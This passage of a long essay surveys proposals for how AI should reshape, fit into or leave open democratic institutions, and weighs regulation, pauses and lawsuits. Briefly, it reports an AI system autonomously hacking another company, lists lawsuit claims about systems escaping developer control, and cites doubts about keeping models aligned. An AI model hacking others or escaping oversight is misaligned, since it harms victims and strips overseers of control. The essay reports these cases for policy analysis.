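The line between politics and administration is also hard to draw. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi take an example from the organisational theorist Herbert Simon. The Work Projects Administration, a US jobs agency of the Depression, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. There is no formula for how much of one goal is worth giving up for the other. Officials at every level make such choices as they carry out policy, so a machine that took over their work would be making political decisions too. Ball told EconTalk that automating politics seems to him a "category error". If Farrell and Shalizi are right, automating much of the technocracy, as he wants to do, would be the same error.

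Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that language models can weigh such trade-offs well. That doubt may soon be outdated, but the point about politics would still hold, because even an extremely capable machine would be choosing between groups of citizens. They quote an earlier essay in which Ball imagined managers saying "jump" and millions of agents answering "how high?" He noted that this would suit the theory that a president should have complete control of the executive branch. An automated administration could therefore strengthen the presidency, which Ball has come to distrust.

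### Where a design might come from

Ball offers almost no design for the institutions he expects. The writer Georg Diez, in openDemocracy's *Frontier Politics*, suggests looking to the frontier AI labs for one. He thinks democracy has no counterpart to these labs, which work with 21st-century tools while parties and parliaments keep their 19th-century forms. He would borrow some of the labs' habits, such as small teams that start projects without asking permission, quick changes of course, and a presumption that old arrangements should go unless there is a good reason to keep them. He would not copy the labs themselves, which he regards as secretive and run by a few people who believe they have the right to steer AI for everyone.

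Diez takes his picture of these habits largely from one former OpenAI employee. They may also suit a lab because a failed research project mainly wastes the lab's own time and money. But when a ministry abandons a benefits scheme halfway through, the people who relied on it have no alternative. That is a good reason to require evidence that the new arrangement works, at least where people cannot opt out.

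In *Reimagining Democracy* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls representative government a "hack" for an age when travel and communication were hard. He suggests that people could now choose representatives by age group, or even by birthday, instead of by district. Like voting on every bill from home, this is not better just because it is possible. Grouping voters by birthday would separate people who share the same roads, schools and floods.

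### Hall's three layers

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, has a fuller plan. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, he starts with the Marquis de Condorcet, the 18th-century mathematician who credited the printing press with the Enlightenment because it multiplied copies of any work at small expense. Hall argues that printing made information cheap and that AI makes intelligence cheap, because it can also find the information, analyse it and help a reader understand it. He therefore expects AI to change politics even more than printing did.

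Hall acknowledges that printing brought Europe roughly two centuries of religious war, massacre and propaganda before the continent had absorbed the change, and he doubts that anyone can wait that long again. He also notes that many places had their own presses, whereas a few companies run the leading AI models and can change them remotely. The comparison is good evidence that cheap intelligence will change politics, but this difference makes it much weaker evidence that the change will favour citizens.

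Hall uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see more clearly, understand trade-offs, contest power and act, not a machine that solves politics. His plan has three layers, of which the information layer is the least controversial. He cites Snyder and Strömberg's research on American newspapers, which found that where the press covered politicians more closely, voters knew more about them and voted less by party, and their legislators worked harder. He hopes AI could do the same on a larger scale, but it first has to overcome political bias, a reliance on poor sources and widespread public mistrust. He proposes better tests of how models handle political questions, forecasting contests judged against actual events, and new ways to pay news organisations for access to their work. Someone who wanted to keep every existing institution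 could support all of these proposals.

The representation layer goes further. Voters have little time to watch their representatives, who can therefore follow their own ideology, make deals with special interests or get lazy. Hall would give everyone an AI delegate that follows politics, files comments, negotiates or votes on their behalf. It could monitor school board meetings, flag decisions that affect its user and claim benefits the user has missed. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine a stronger version that casts its user's votes in real time.

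Hall's own experiments suggest that today's agents drift from their users' views and are easy to trick, and he treats both as engineering problems. He wants to start where mistakes would do little harm, such as shareholder votes, and notes that JPMorgan is already building an AI system to vote on $7 trillion of client assets. He also worries about who owns the models. If a citizen tells her AI delegate to file a complaint against the company whose model it runs on, she can't know whether it will do its best. Hall proposes a duty like a trustee's, along with technical checks that would make a breach detectable.

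The governance layer needs rules for the companies and the delegates. Companies have published their own documents, including Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but each company writes, interprets and enforces its document and can change it at any time. Hall wants binding rules, possibly negotiated at a convention. He suggests that a company could accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work, on condition that its competitors do the same, as states do in arms control.

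He sees three reasons why a company might give up power (fear of government action, commercial advantage and public pressure) and admits that none is strong enough at present. His reliance on the first is also circular. He turns to the companies because the government is too slow, but a slow government cannot threaten them much, so the governance layer seems to need a working state before it can begin.

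### Krier's bargaining agents

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, proposes letting AI agents settle many conflicts that governments now settle with rules. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a deal that left both better off than a ban or unrestricted pollution would. Bargaining is usually hard because people have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that agents could do all of this almost instantly.

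In his main example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma asks a high price for letting diesel trucks onto the street. A delivery truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents can form a coalition and name a single price, which poor neighbourhoods can rarely do today.

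A developer who needs the consent of every homeowner faces a harder problem, because any one of them can demand an absurd sum. Krier proposes a club in which each owner privately states the least they would accept, and software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He thinks owners would answer honestly, since overstating could prevent the deal and would not increase their own payment. But overstating can sometimes increase an owner's payment. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30. The lowest common price that satisfies all of them is 30, so the developer pays 90. If the third owner claims to need 40, all three receive 40, and the deal still goes ahead as long as the project is worth at least 120 to the developer. The club could remove the temptation by fixing the price before anyone answers, but then it would sometimes lose deals that could have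 benefited everyone. Krier's other safeguard is a tax on whatever value an owner claims, which would at least make overstating expensive.

Prices also favour people with money. Krier concedes that a poor farmer might sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs the cash. He would subsidise agents for people who cannot afford them, and for some questions he would replace prices with a democratic mode in which everyone's agent has equal weight. Whoever decides which mode applies to a question will often determine who wins, and Krier's own examples show how hard that decision is. He lists the character of a neighbourhood among the matters for equal votes, but settles a dispute over an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood by price.

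Krier leaves much to the state. Agents can't settle whether residents start with a right to clean air or drivers with a right to the road, so he would begin from existing law and let democratic politics change it. The state, which he calls a "framework guarantor", would also enforce the agents' contracts and prevent harms that no payment could compensate for, such as an engineered pandemic. His agents would therefore depend on a republic and could not replace it. In a January 2026 comment, Krier (2026) said that technologists should help reform liberal democracy instead of trying to "recreate politics from first principles". He imagined a local councillor with 1,000 agents, and residents with better tools for holding her to account.

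These ideas are starting to receive public money. Obadia (2026) wrote a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The thesis describes AI agents that act as people's "faithful representatives" and negotiate for them.

### Founding a republic from a weak position

Founders of new institutions need good judgement and a procedure their opponents will accept, and a failing republic is likely to be short of both. Ball admits that Americans may have "no more virtue or wisdom to fuel such a founding". If the presidency is as strong and Congress as weak as he says, the presidency is also in the best position to write the new rules. Acemoglu and Robinson's model supports the same conclusion, because early advantages tend to grow in it.

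Ball can reply that foundings usually follow failures. He counts several foundings in American history, and in *New Sages Unrivalled*, an essay quoted on a reader's blog, he takes heart from the thought that "America has always winged it". The Constitution did replace a national government too weak to levy taxes. But the states had working legislatures, which gave the founders somewhere to submit their plan for approval. The American founding also worked, so reasoning from it alone leaves out attempts that went badly. The French were improvising at about the same time, and Condorcet, who died during the Terror, wrote the book that Hall admires while hiding from revolutionaries he had helped to empower.

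Talk of a dying republic may also do harm. Ball told EconTalk that he wrote *Clawed* in about two hours and spent longer deciding whether to publish it. He said republics depend on a shared belief in them, and he did not want to help start something like a bank run. He published it anyway because he thought he could no longer write honestly about AI without saying it.

Farrell makes a different objection, which he first raised against schemes for public deliberation about AI. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, he writes that actual democracy is a struggle over power and resources, and that at its best it keeps the struggle peaceful. He and Hahrie Han argue in *AI and Democratic Publics* that scholars who picture democracy mainly as deliberation ask the wrong questions about AI. The objection applies only partly to Hall, who includes contesting power in his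 definition and says that no amount of intelligence can undo conflicts of values. But most of his concrete proposals would make people better informed or better represented. A new order would also have to bind the people who lost the fight over founding it, and making those people smarter may help them see their losses even more clearly.

Mounk doubts that ordinary people would take part. Most have little interest in the details of policy, so schemes that open decisions to everyone tend to attract special interests and people with extreme views. AI delegates are the best answer to this so far, because they would also represent people who have little interest in policy. But a delegate is a company's model of what a citizen wants, so using delegates makes it more important who builds them.

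### The builders and the missing holder

Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that a small number of private firms are already writing the rules of a new political order without input from citizens. If so, a republic that rebuilt itself with those firms' models would be asking the firms to help draft the limits on their own power. Several people who propose new institutions also have ties to the industry. Krier works for Google DeepMind, and Hall discloses that he advises Meta and the crypto arm of the investment firm a16z. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, and Hall criticizes the companies more harshly than many outsiders do.

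Krier argues that competition will keep agents loyal, because a user whose agent serves somebody else will switch to another provider, and switching will be almost effortless. Such easy switching seems doubtful for the agents he describes, which learn a person's values over years of conversation, unless users can take their profiles with them. Krier wants users to control their profiles, but companies have a reason to make leaving hard. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by economists on markets with AI agents, concludes that much depends on whether agents work within one platform or across several. Competition between agents also does little to limit the power of model developers if all the agents run on a handful of models.

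Lazar and Pascal raise the prior question of whether democracies should allow companies to pursue AGI at all, and warn that the public may miss its chance to shape the effort. People who plan to rebuild institutions with AI have mostly assumed that the answer is yes.

Ball is right to warn that democratic control and governmental control are different things, as the 2025 tariffs showed, but he doesn't say who should hold control instead. He told Mounk that frontier AI should stay in private hands under fairly light regulation, and compared government ownership of it to government ownership of every bank. That arrangement would leave control with the companies' executives, so Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives would still apply. Hall and Krier would give more control to citizens and their delegates, but the companies can alter the delegates.

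Courts and independent inspectors could restrain the companies, but courts are part of the state, and inspectors would need the state's help against a company that ignored them. Anyone who proposes control outside government should therefore say who could order a company to stop and how citizens could replace that person. Ball has good reasons for thinking that this person should not always be the President, but most of the alternatives that seem workable still depend on a public institution, such as a court, a legislature or a state government.

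## The view that AI should be fitted to existing democratic institutions

If control over frontier AI has to rest with a court, a legislature or a state government anyway, a republic could start with the ones it already has. People who hold this view give the clearest "no" when asked whether AI should change which political future a society aims for. Courts and parliaments have had centuries to develop checks and to get losers used to accepting decisions, and a new institution would start with neither. *AI as Social Technology*, by Farrell and Shalizi, adds that sweeping visions of AI transforming politics, including Hall's, are more likely to lead smart people astray than to guide public action.

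People who hold this view disagree about how fast AI is moving. Some expect it to spread slowly enough that ordinary laws, courts and elections can handle it. Others want governments to slow it down until those institutions have had time to decide.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic government measures nor a technical breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can still have major effects.

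They distinguish stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, people and firms start using the products, and industries gradually reorganise around them. Invention can be very fast while reorganisation stays slow. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The big gains came only after factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

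AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection. Most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old.

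Slow spread is valuable to a republic because it leaves time to make rules. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Every step between a new model and its use therefore gives a legislature, a court or a professional body a chance to intervene. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers that curb trading. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on improving society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm. They do not oppose regulation, and a review in Jotwell points out that their argument does not undermine the case for laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

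### Slow spread and the evidence of 2026

The models have improved a great deal since that essay. In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, who tests new models for his newsletter One Useful Thing, reported in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would work for up to a dozen hours on instructions several pages long. Kapoor and Narayanan had already accepted in May that there was "mounting evidence" of agents working alone for very long periods on some tasks. This progress is consistent with their prediction that AI's effects would be slow even if capabilities kept advancing quickly.

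The evidence on jobs has mostly supported their view. By May, US growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Radiology is a good example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but Prospect reported in 2025 that the clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke.

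But AI can cause political trouble long before the economy reorganises. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts the claims about jobs in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay but rejects those about risk, because new abilities and dangers keep surprising even the developers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process organisations follow to adopt new software. In July 2026 an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

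AI companies are also adopting AI very quickly. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Anthropic has since estimated that AI led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision (cited in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). That is still some way from self-improvement without people. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as the time a drug trial takes. This argument works well for medicine but less well for AI research, much of which happens inside computers.

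The Department of War is an even more awkward case for them. They predicted that AI would keep spreading slowly wherever the stakes are high, yet the department used Claude for classified work and then moved most of that work to other models within months of the quarrel. This is probably because many of the speed limits they describe are laws, such as the American rules on medical devices and the EU's AI Act, and the EU act does not cover military systems. Slow spread is therefore partly a result of institutions doing their job, so it doesn't prove that institutions will cope where they are weak.

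Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this weakness, saying that the United States is "not great at normal policymaking" because decades of added veto points and procedures have hobbled the government. By May 2026 they could find no concrete federal action even on measures that their opponents also support, such as transparency and audits, although members of Congress have since proposed several bills. Ball made a similar diagnosis but concluded that people should think about what comes after the present republic. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people should repair it, partly because dealing with the next dangerous technology will also require a working government.

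### Whose power a use of AI increases

A legislature that has time still needs a way to tell good uses of AI from bad ones. In *Rewiring Democracy*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) judge each use by whether it spreads power or concentrates it, because they think AI amplifies power.

Most political campaigns are local and have little money, so cheap AI tools can help first-time candidates compete with established ones. In a legislature, AI could help members write more detailed laws, leaving the executive less to fill in. That could matter a great deal, because the executive based the 2025 tariffs on a single word in an old law. But Schneier and Sanders also expect AI to give civil servants more influence over private companies, by automating either the enforcement or the non-enforcement of regulations. The legislature and the executive could therefore use similar software to take power from each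 other.

One advantage of the test is that people can apply it without forecasting the future of AI. It also fits the republican concern with masters, since it applies to well-meaning officials and companies as much as to bad ones. Its main difficulty is that a single use of AI can both spread and concentrate power. If a thousand new candidates all run their campaigns with one company's model, power spreads among the candidates while the company gains influence over all of them. Somebody has to decide which effect matters more, and the test includes no rule for deciding.

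According to Schneier on Security, the book's programme is to regulate AI, resist harmful uses, use it responsibly in public services and renovate democratic institutions. Renovation blurs the line between fitting AI to old institutions and building new ones. Schneier and Sanders have, for example, imagined AI proxies that vote on people's behalf. Going case by case is also risky, because many small changes that each look acceptable could add up to an outcome nobody would have chosen. The philosopher William MacAskill criticises piecemeal reform for lacking a sense of direction.

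### Slowing AI until institutions can decide

Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly leave companies free to develop AI and concentrate on how people use it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, would for now stop companies from building systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argues that useful tools can be strong in one or two of these properties, but that a system strong in all three could replace people instead of helping them.

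He would do this with familiar legal instruments. Companies would report how much computation they use, the law would cap the amount, and developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for harm those systems cause, even if the developers were not negligent. He suggested a cap of a thousand septillion calculations for training one model. Our World in Data estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came just under that cap in September 2026. The cap looked like a precaution against systems far in the future when he proposed it, but it would now stop companies from training much larger models.

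The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took a milder position. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" and that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants other countries to agree to four guardrails while Britain chairs the G20 next year. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and bad actors should not get hold of the technology.

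Burnham did not ask for a halt, and several of his other measures build the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. His government has put another £500 million into testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It is also passing a bill that would require essential services such as energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers have so far promised only to review whether the new rules should also apply to government services, even though a recent attack, which Burnham suspected AI tools had made possible, hit the Department for Work and Pensions.

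Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control may commit him to more than he asked for. Faisal reports that the day before Burnham spoke, the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, wrote to him that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. It added that no reliable evidence shows that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe. If humans must always keep control, and nobody can show how to do so with the next generation of systems, it is hard to see why companies should be free to build that generation now. Burnham could answer that people can control an imperfect system by watching it closely and shutting it down. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of control isn't particularly hard, but the institute's letter is a good reason to doubt them.

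### The lawsuits

Four American nonprofits had already gone further than Burnham. On 12 November, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to halt further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They argue in their complaint that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

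The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, the development of AGI or superintelligence, and the release of systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The list mixes things that AI systems have allegedly done with things that companies only hope to build. Courts have long experience with harm that has already happened, but to forbid AGI, a judge would have to define it and predict what it would do, which is closer to a legislature's work.

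Narrower cases may achieve more. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September it asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. The timing suggests that a state attorney general can put real pressure on a frontier company without any new law, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons to pause. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, asking courts to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

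### The argument from consent

Many who want to slow AI say that the public has not agreed to its development. AI companies openly say that they are trying to build machines that outdo people at most mental work, and some of their leaders think this could end in disaster. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Everyone would bear that risk, but no electorate has voted to take it. They argue that in a republic a few executives have no right to impose such a change on everyone else.

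LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) describes regulation as a duty to present and future voters, and says that smarter-than-human AI is "not what we want". Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, urged Canadian members of parliament to stop the development of superintelligence. As openparliament.ca records, he told them that the companies are open about their goal, so governments can already act on it.

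Taken literally, the argument would also count against the printing press and the car, which nobody voted for, and free countries do not usually make inventors ask the public for permission. Supporters of a halt therefore have to explain why AI is different. Their best explanation is that it could do irreversible harm to people who never chose to use it. The strength of that explanation depends on how large the risk is, and Amodei's figure is only one person's estimate. Still, the worry is hard for the companies to dismiss because their own leaders keep repeating it.

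The claim that voters have had no say is also exaggerated. Americans elected a president who favours rapid development to stay ahead of China, and in November 2026 they gave Congress to Democrats who stress the need for regulation. Voters were weighing many other issues in both elections, so neither result shows much about what they want done with AI. The argument from consent is strongest as a demand to put the question to the public properly. Voters might then tell the companies to carry on, perhaps for the sake of new medicines, and anyone who had argued from consent would have to accept that answer.

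For that reason, consent is a much stronger argument for a pause that ends in a decision than for a permanent ban. It also makes a lawsuit an odd way to proceed, because a Superior Court judge in San Francisco answers to the voters of one city, while an order to stop development would affect people worldwide who use these models or hope to benefit from them.

### Rivals and the power to enforce a halt

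The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears falling behind China. Kapoor and Narayanan explain this worry in more detail. They argue that hostile states can match the best American models within months, because the main techniques are well known and some companies publish models that anyone can download. They think AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, which nuclear weapons require and which is hard to get. If they are right, an American halt would give up the country's lead and gain the world very little time.

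This reply has two weak points. How fast rivals catch up with a leader does not show how fast they would move without one, and if they learn partly by studying American models, a halt would slow them too. Aguirre would also dispute the claim about bottlenecks, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips that very few factories can make. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that one discovery that made training much cheaper would break any system of control that relied on scarcity. Nobody knows when such a discovery might come, so the case for a halt is much stronger if the main rivals agree to one. Burnham's plan for the G20 at least starts with other governments.

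Enforcement is a harder problem for people who want a halt for the sake of democracy. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government would need to license new models and restrict downloadable ones to keep dangerous models out of circulation. It might even end up restricting where researchers can work. They already see the designation of Anthropic as a worrying example of state control. A department that punished a supplier over its contract terms could refuse a licence for the same reason. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a stronger state can push a balanced country out of the corridor in this way.

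Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. Officials imposed export controls, proposed that the government always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. The comparison is a useful warning about overreach, but encryption mostly protected its users, and nobody worried that it might escape from its developers.

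Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government process. A cap on computation passed by Congress would be less extraordinary than they might expect. It would act before the harm, but it would not bypass the normal process. If the danger is that a company loses control of its own system, the cap would also burden the party responsible. A limit fixed in law leaves officials less room to reward friends and punish critics than a licence does. Officials would still have to inspect data centres, and someone would have to adjust the limit as researchers learned to do more with less computation. Free countries give inspectors strong powers over banks and aircraft without becoming despotic, but they rely on courts and legislatures to keep the inspectors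 in check.

### What institutions may lose by using AI

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue that AI damages democratic institutions even when nobody misuses it. They focus on the rule of law, universities, the free press and civic life. Schneier, in Plutopia News Network's *Bruce Schneier*, describes democracy as an information-processing system that turns citizens' preferences into policy. Hartzog and Silbey think institutions depend much more on people, and last because those who know the work notice when a rule fails, argue about it openly and trust one another enough to change it.

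In their view, AI weakens each part of this. People who hand their work to a machine lose the expertise to judge it, decisions come without open reasoning that others could challenge, and people who consult a machine deal with one another less. Suppose a court lets software draft its judgments. Even if the drafts are excellent, the clerks no longer learn to write them, the judges argue with each other less, and the losing party receives reasons that no person worked out.

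The essay has about 40 pages and 166 footnotes, according to Curmudgucation's *Paper* (2026). Its argument is based on research and examples from many fields and on how AI systems work. This kind of evidence can explain how the damage would happen and make it believable, but it can't show how common the damage is or how much AI an institution can safely use. To find that out, researchers would have to compare courts or newsrooms that rely heavily on AI with similar ones that don't, and separate the effect of AI from older troubles. Public trust in institutions, for example, has been falling for years, according to a review in Jotwell.

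The conclusion is therefore stronger than the evidence. The Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) quotes Hartzog and Silbey describing democratic institutions as "on death row". Even Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who admires the essay, writes in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that its argument is really about current approaches, not every kind of AI people could build. Hartzog and Silbey also say that institutions will dissolve "without rules" to limit AI, which leaves open the possibility that good rules could save them.

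If they are even partly right, the slow spread of AI is less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The circuit breakers of 2010 followed a crash that everyone could see. When a profession gradually loses its skill, there may be no such visible event, and the people best able to notice are the ones losing the skill. A court that wanted to guard against this would have to act before it had proof, perhaps by letting judges use AI to search past cases but requiring them to write their own reasons.

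## The view that the choice of political future should be kept open

Nobody yet understands well which institutions would suit a society with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field. Some people therefore want to leave the choice to people who will know more, and to avoid steps that later generations could not undo. The philosopher William MacAskill has made the most ambitious case for this view. Dean Ball, who thinks the American republic is dying, has made a more cautious one, mostly as an argument about when to regulate.

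### A way station instead of a destination

MacAskill works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses "viatopia", meaning "by way of this place", for an intermediate stage at which society is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

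MacAskill rejects two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim straight for it. He writes that from Plato's *Republic* onwards, these societies have tended to look dystopian to later readers, and he expects our descendants to be just as appalled by any ideal society people design today. The philosopher Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering" avoids that mistake. As MacAskill describes it, reformers solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without an overall picture of where society should go. He sees a lot in its favour but thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive together, because reformers then need some way to rank them. For example, a government might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain time for security and wiser decisions.

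MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a piecemeal reformer might rush toward cures for disease, since deaths from disease are plain to see and a permanent authoritarian regime is only a risk. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, replied that if AI might kill everyone soon, that is a near-term problem too. MacAskill answered that such risks are harder to evaluate and that the piecemeal approach offers no way to judge which problem matters more. This criticism is probably too harsh, because a reformer who treated irreversible harms as more urgent would recommend many of the same things as MacAskill without any vision of the far future.

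### Goods for any society, and conditions for steering

John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests equivalents for whole societies: material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

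A society also has to be able to choose its direction, so MacAskill wants a wide variety of futures to stay possible and people to be able and motivated to reflect on their values. Public deliberation should let better arguments win over time, and decision-making should help people get what they value. These arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He calls both lists provisional. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", an idea he and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted earlier, in which a society safe from calamity takes time to debate the best way to live.

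The demand for stability is in tension with the demand to keep futures open, because stability locks something in. MacAskill accepts this and takes the US Constitutional Convention of 1787 as his model. The delegates locked in a set of procedures, but those procedures allowed free debate and later amendment. If they had given one family absolute power, they would have locked in far more.

A footnote to the newsletter version of his essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, precisely defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". That outcome is a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. This definition is less demanding than "on track" suggests. Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100, and a society has a 60 percent chance of a future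 worth 90 and a 40 percent chance of one worth nothing. Its expected value is 54, so it counts as a viatopia, although most people would find those odds frightening.

### Ball's case against early rules

Ball worries that badly chosen laws could bring about the future that people want to avoid. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told 80,000 Hours in September 2025. His example was open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. If open-source models are common, they may keep a few companies from becoming too powerful, and a law that made them hard to publish would remove that protection. But Ball said he did not know whether these models would turn out to be terrible. He also did not know whether AI companies would end up like utilities, all selling much the same product, or like the oil monopoly Standard Oil. He concluded that governments can take small steps now but not big, ambitious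 ones.

Ball also gave a technical example. The models of 2025 were poor at learning new skills while in use. Developers might solve this by letting a model keep far more text in view as it works, in which case the rules for it would hardly need to change. Or they might build a model that rewrites its own internal settings as it learns, so that it keeps changing after an inspector has approved it. A law that assumed one solution could fit the other badly. Ball told Mounk that every AI law contains such assumptions, and he expects AI itself to overturn them.

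Ball's evidence that bad early rules persist is mixed. He complains that the European Union told companies to do a good job with AI before anyone knew what a good job was, and that regulators and companies will spend years working it out. Colorado copied parts of the EU's law and then kept postponing its own, which wastes effort but has hardly locked anyone in. A better example may be Section 230, which Ball mentions for another reason. This American law shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress passed it in 1996, when the web was young, and has left it mostly intact even though politicians in both parties complain about it. But Section 230 made companies less responsible. Businesses come to rely on the absence of a rule just as they do on a rule, so path dependence is an argument against early leniency as well as early strictness.

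Ball thinks governments should act, but he prefers measures that would be useful in many different futures, and his main example is transparency. If companies have to publish how they test for dangers and what they find, the public learns something useful whatever AI becomes. The companies also think harder about their plans, because a court may one day read them. He would let governments act early against threats they already understand well, such as quantum computers breaking today's encryption.

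He has changed his mind as AI has changed. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks, partly because he thought its rules on liability were premature. OpenAI then released its first reasoning model, o1, which persuaded him that serious risks were closer, and the next year he supported the milder SB 53. He says that no disaster happened in between that SB 1047 would have prevented. SB 53 still assumes that models can be picked out by the amount of computation used to train them, an assumption he expects to become outdated.

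### What waiting is worth

California's delay apparently did little harm, but nobody could have been sure of that in advance. An example with invented numbers shows what the decision to wait depends on. Suppose AI is equally likely to end up controlled by a few companies or spread among thousands of small developers. A country can set up a national licensing office, which works best if there are few companies, or rely on local inspectors and the courts, which works best if there are many developers.

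| | A few companies | Many developers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing office | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Inspectors and courts | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Committing now to either design is worth 6. If the country waits until it knows how AI has developed, it can choose the better design, which will be worth 10 or 8, for an average of 9. If the delay reduces that value by 1, waiting is worth 8.

Suppose there is a chance, q, that someone else fixes the outcome while the country waits, and that this outcome is worth 0. For example, one company might become too powerful for any government to regulate. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − q), which beats committing only if q is below 25 percent. Waiting is worth 7.2 if q is 10 percent, but only 4.8 if q is 40 percent.

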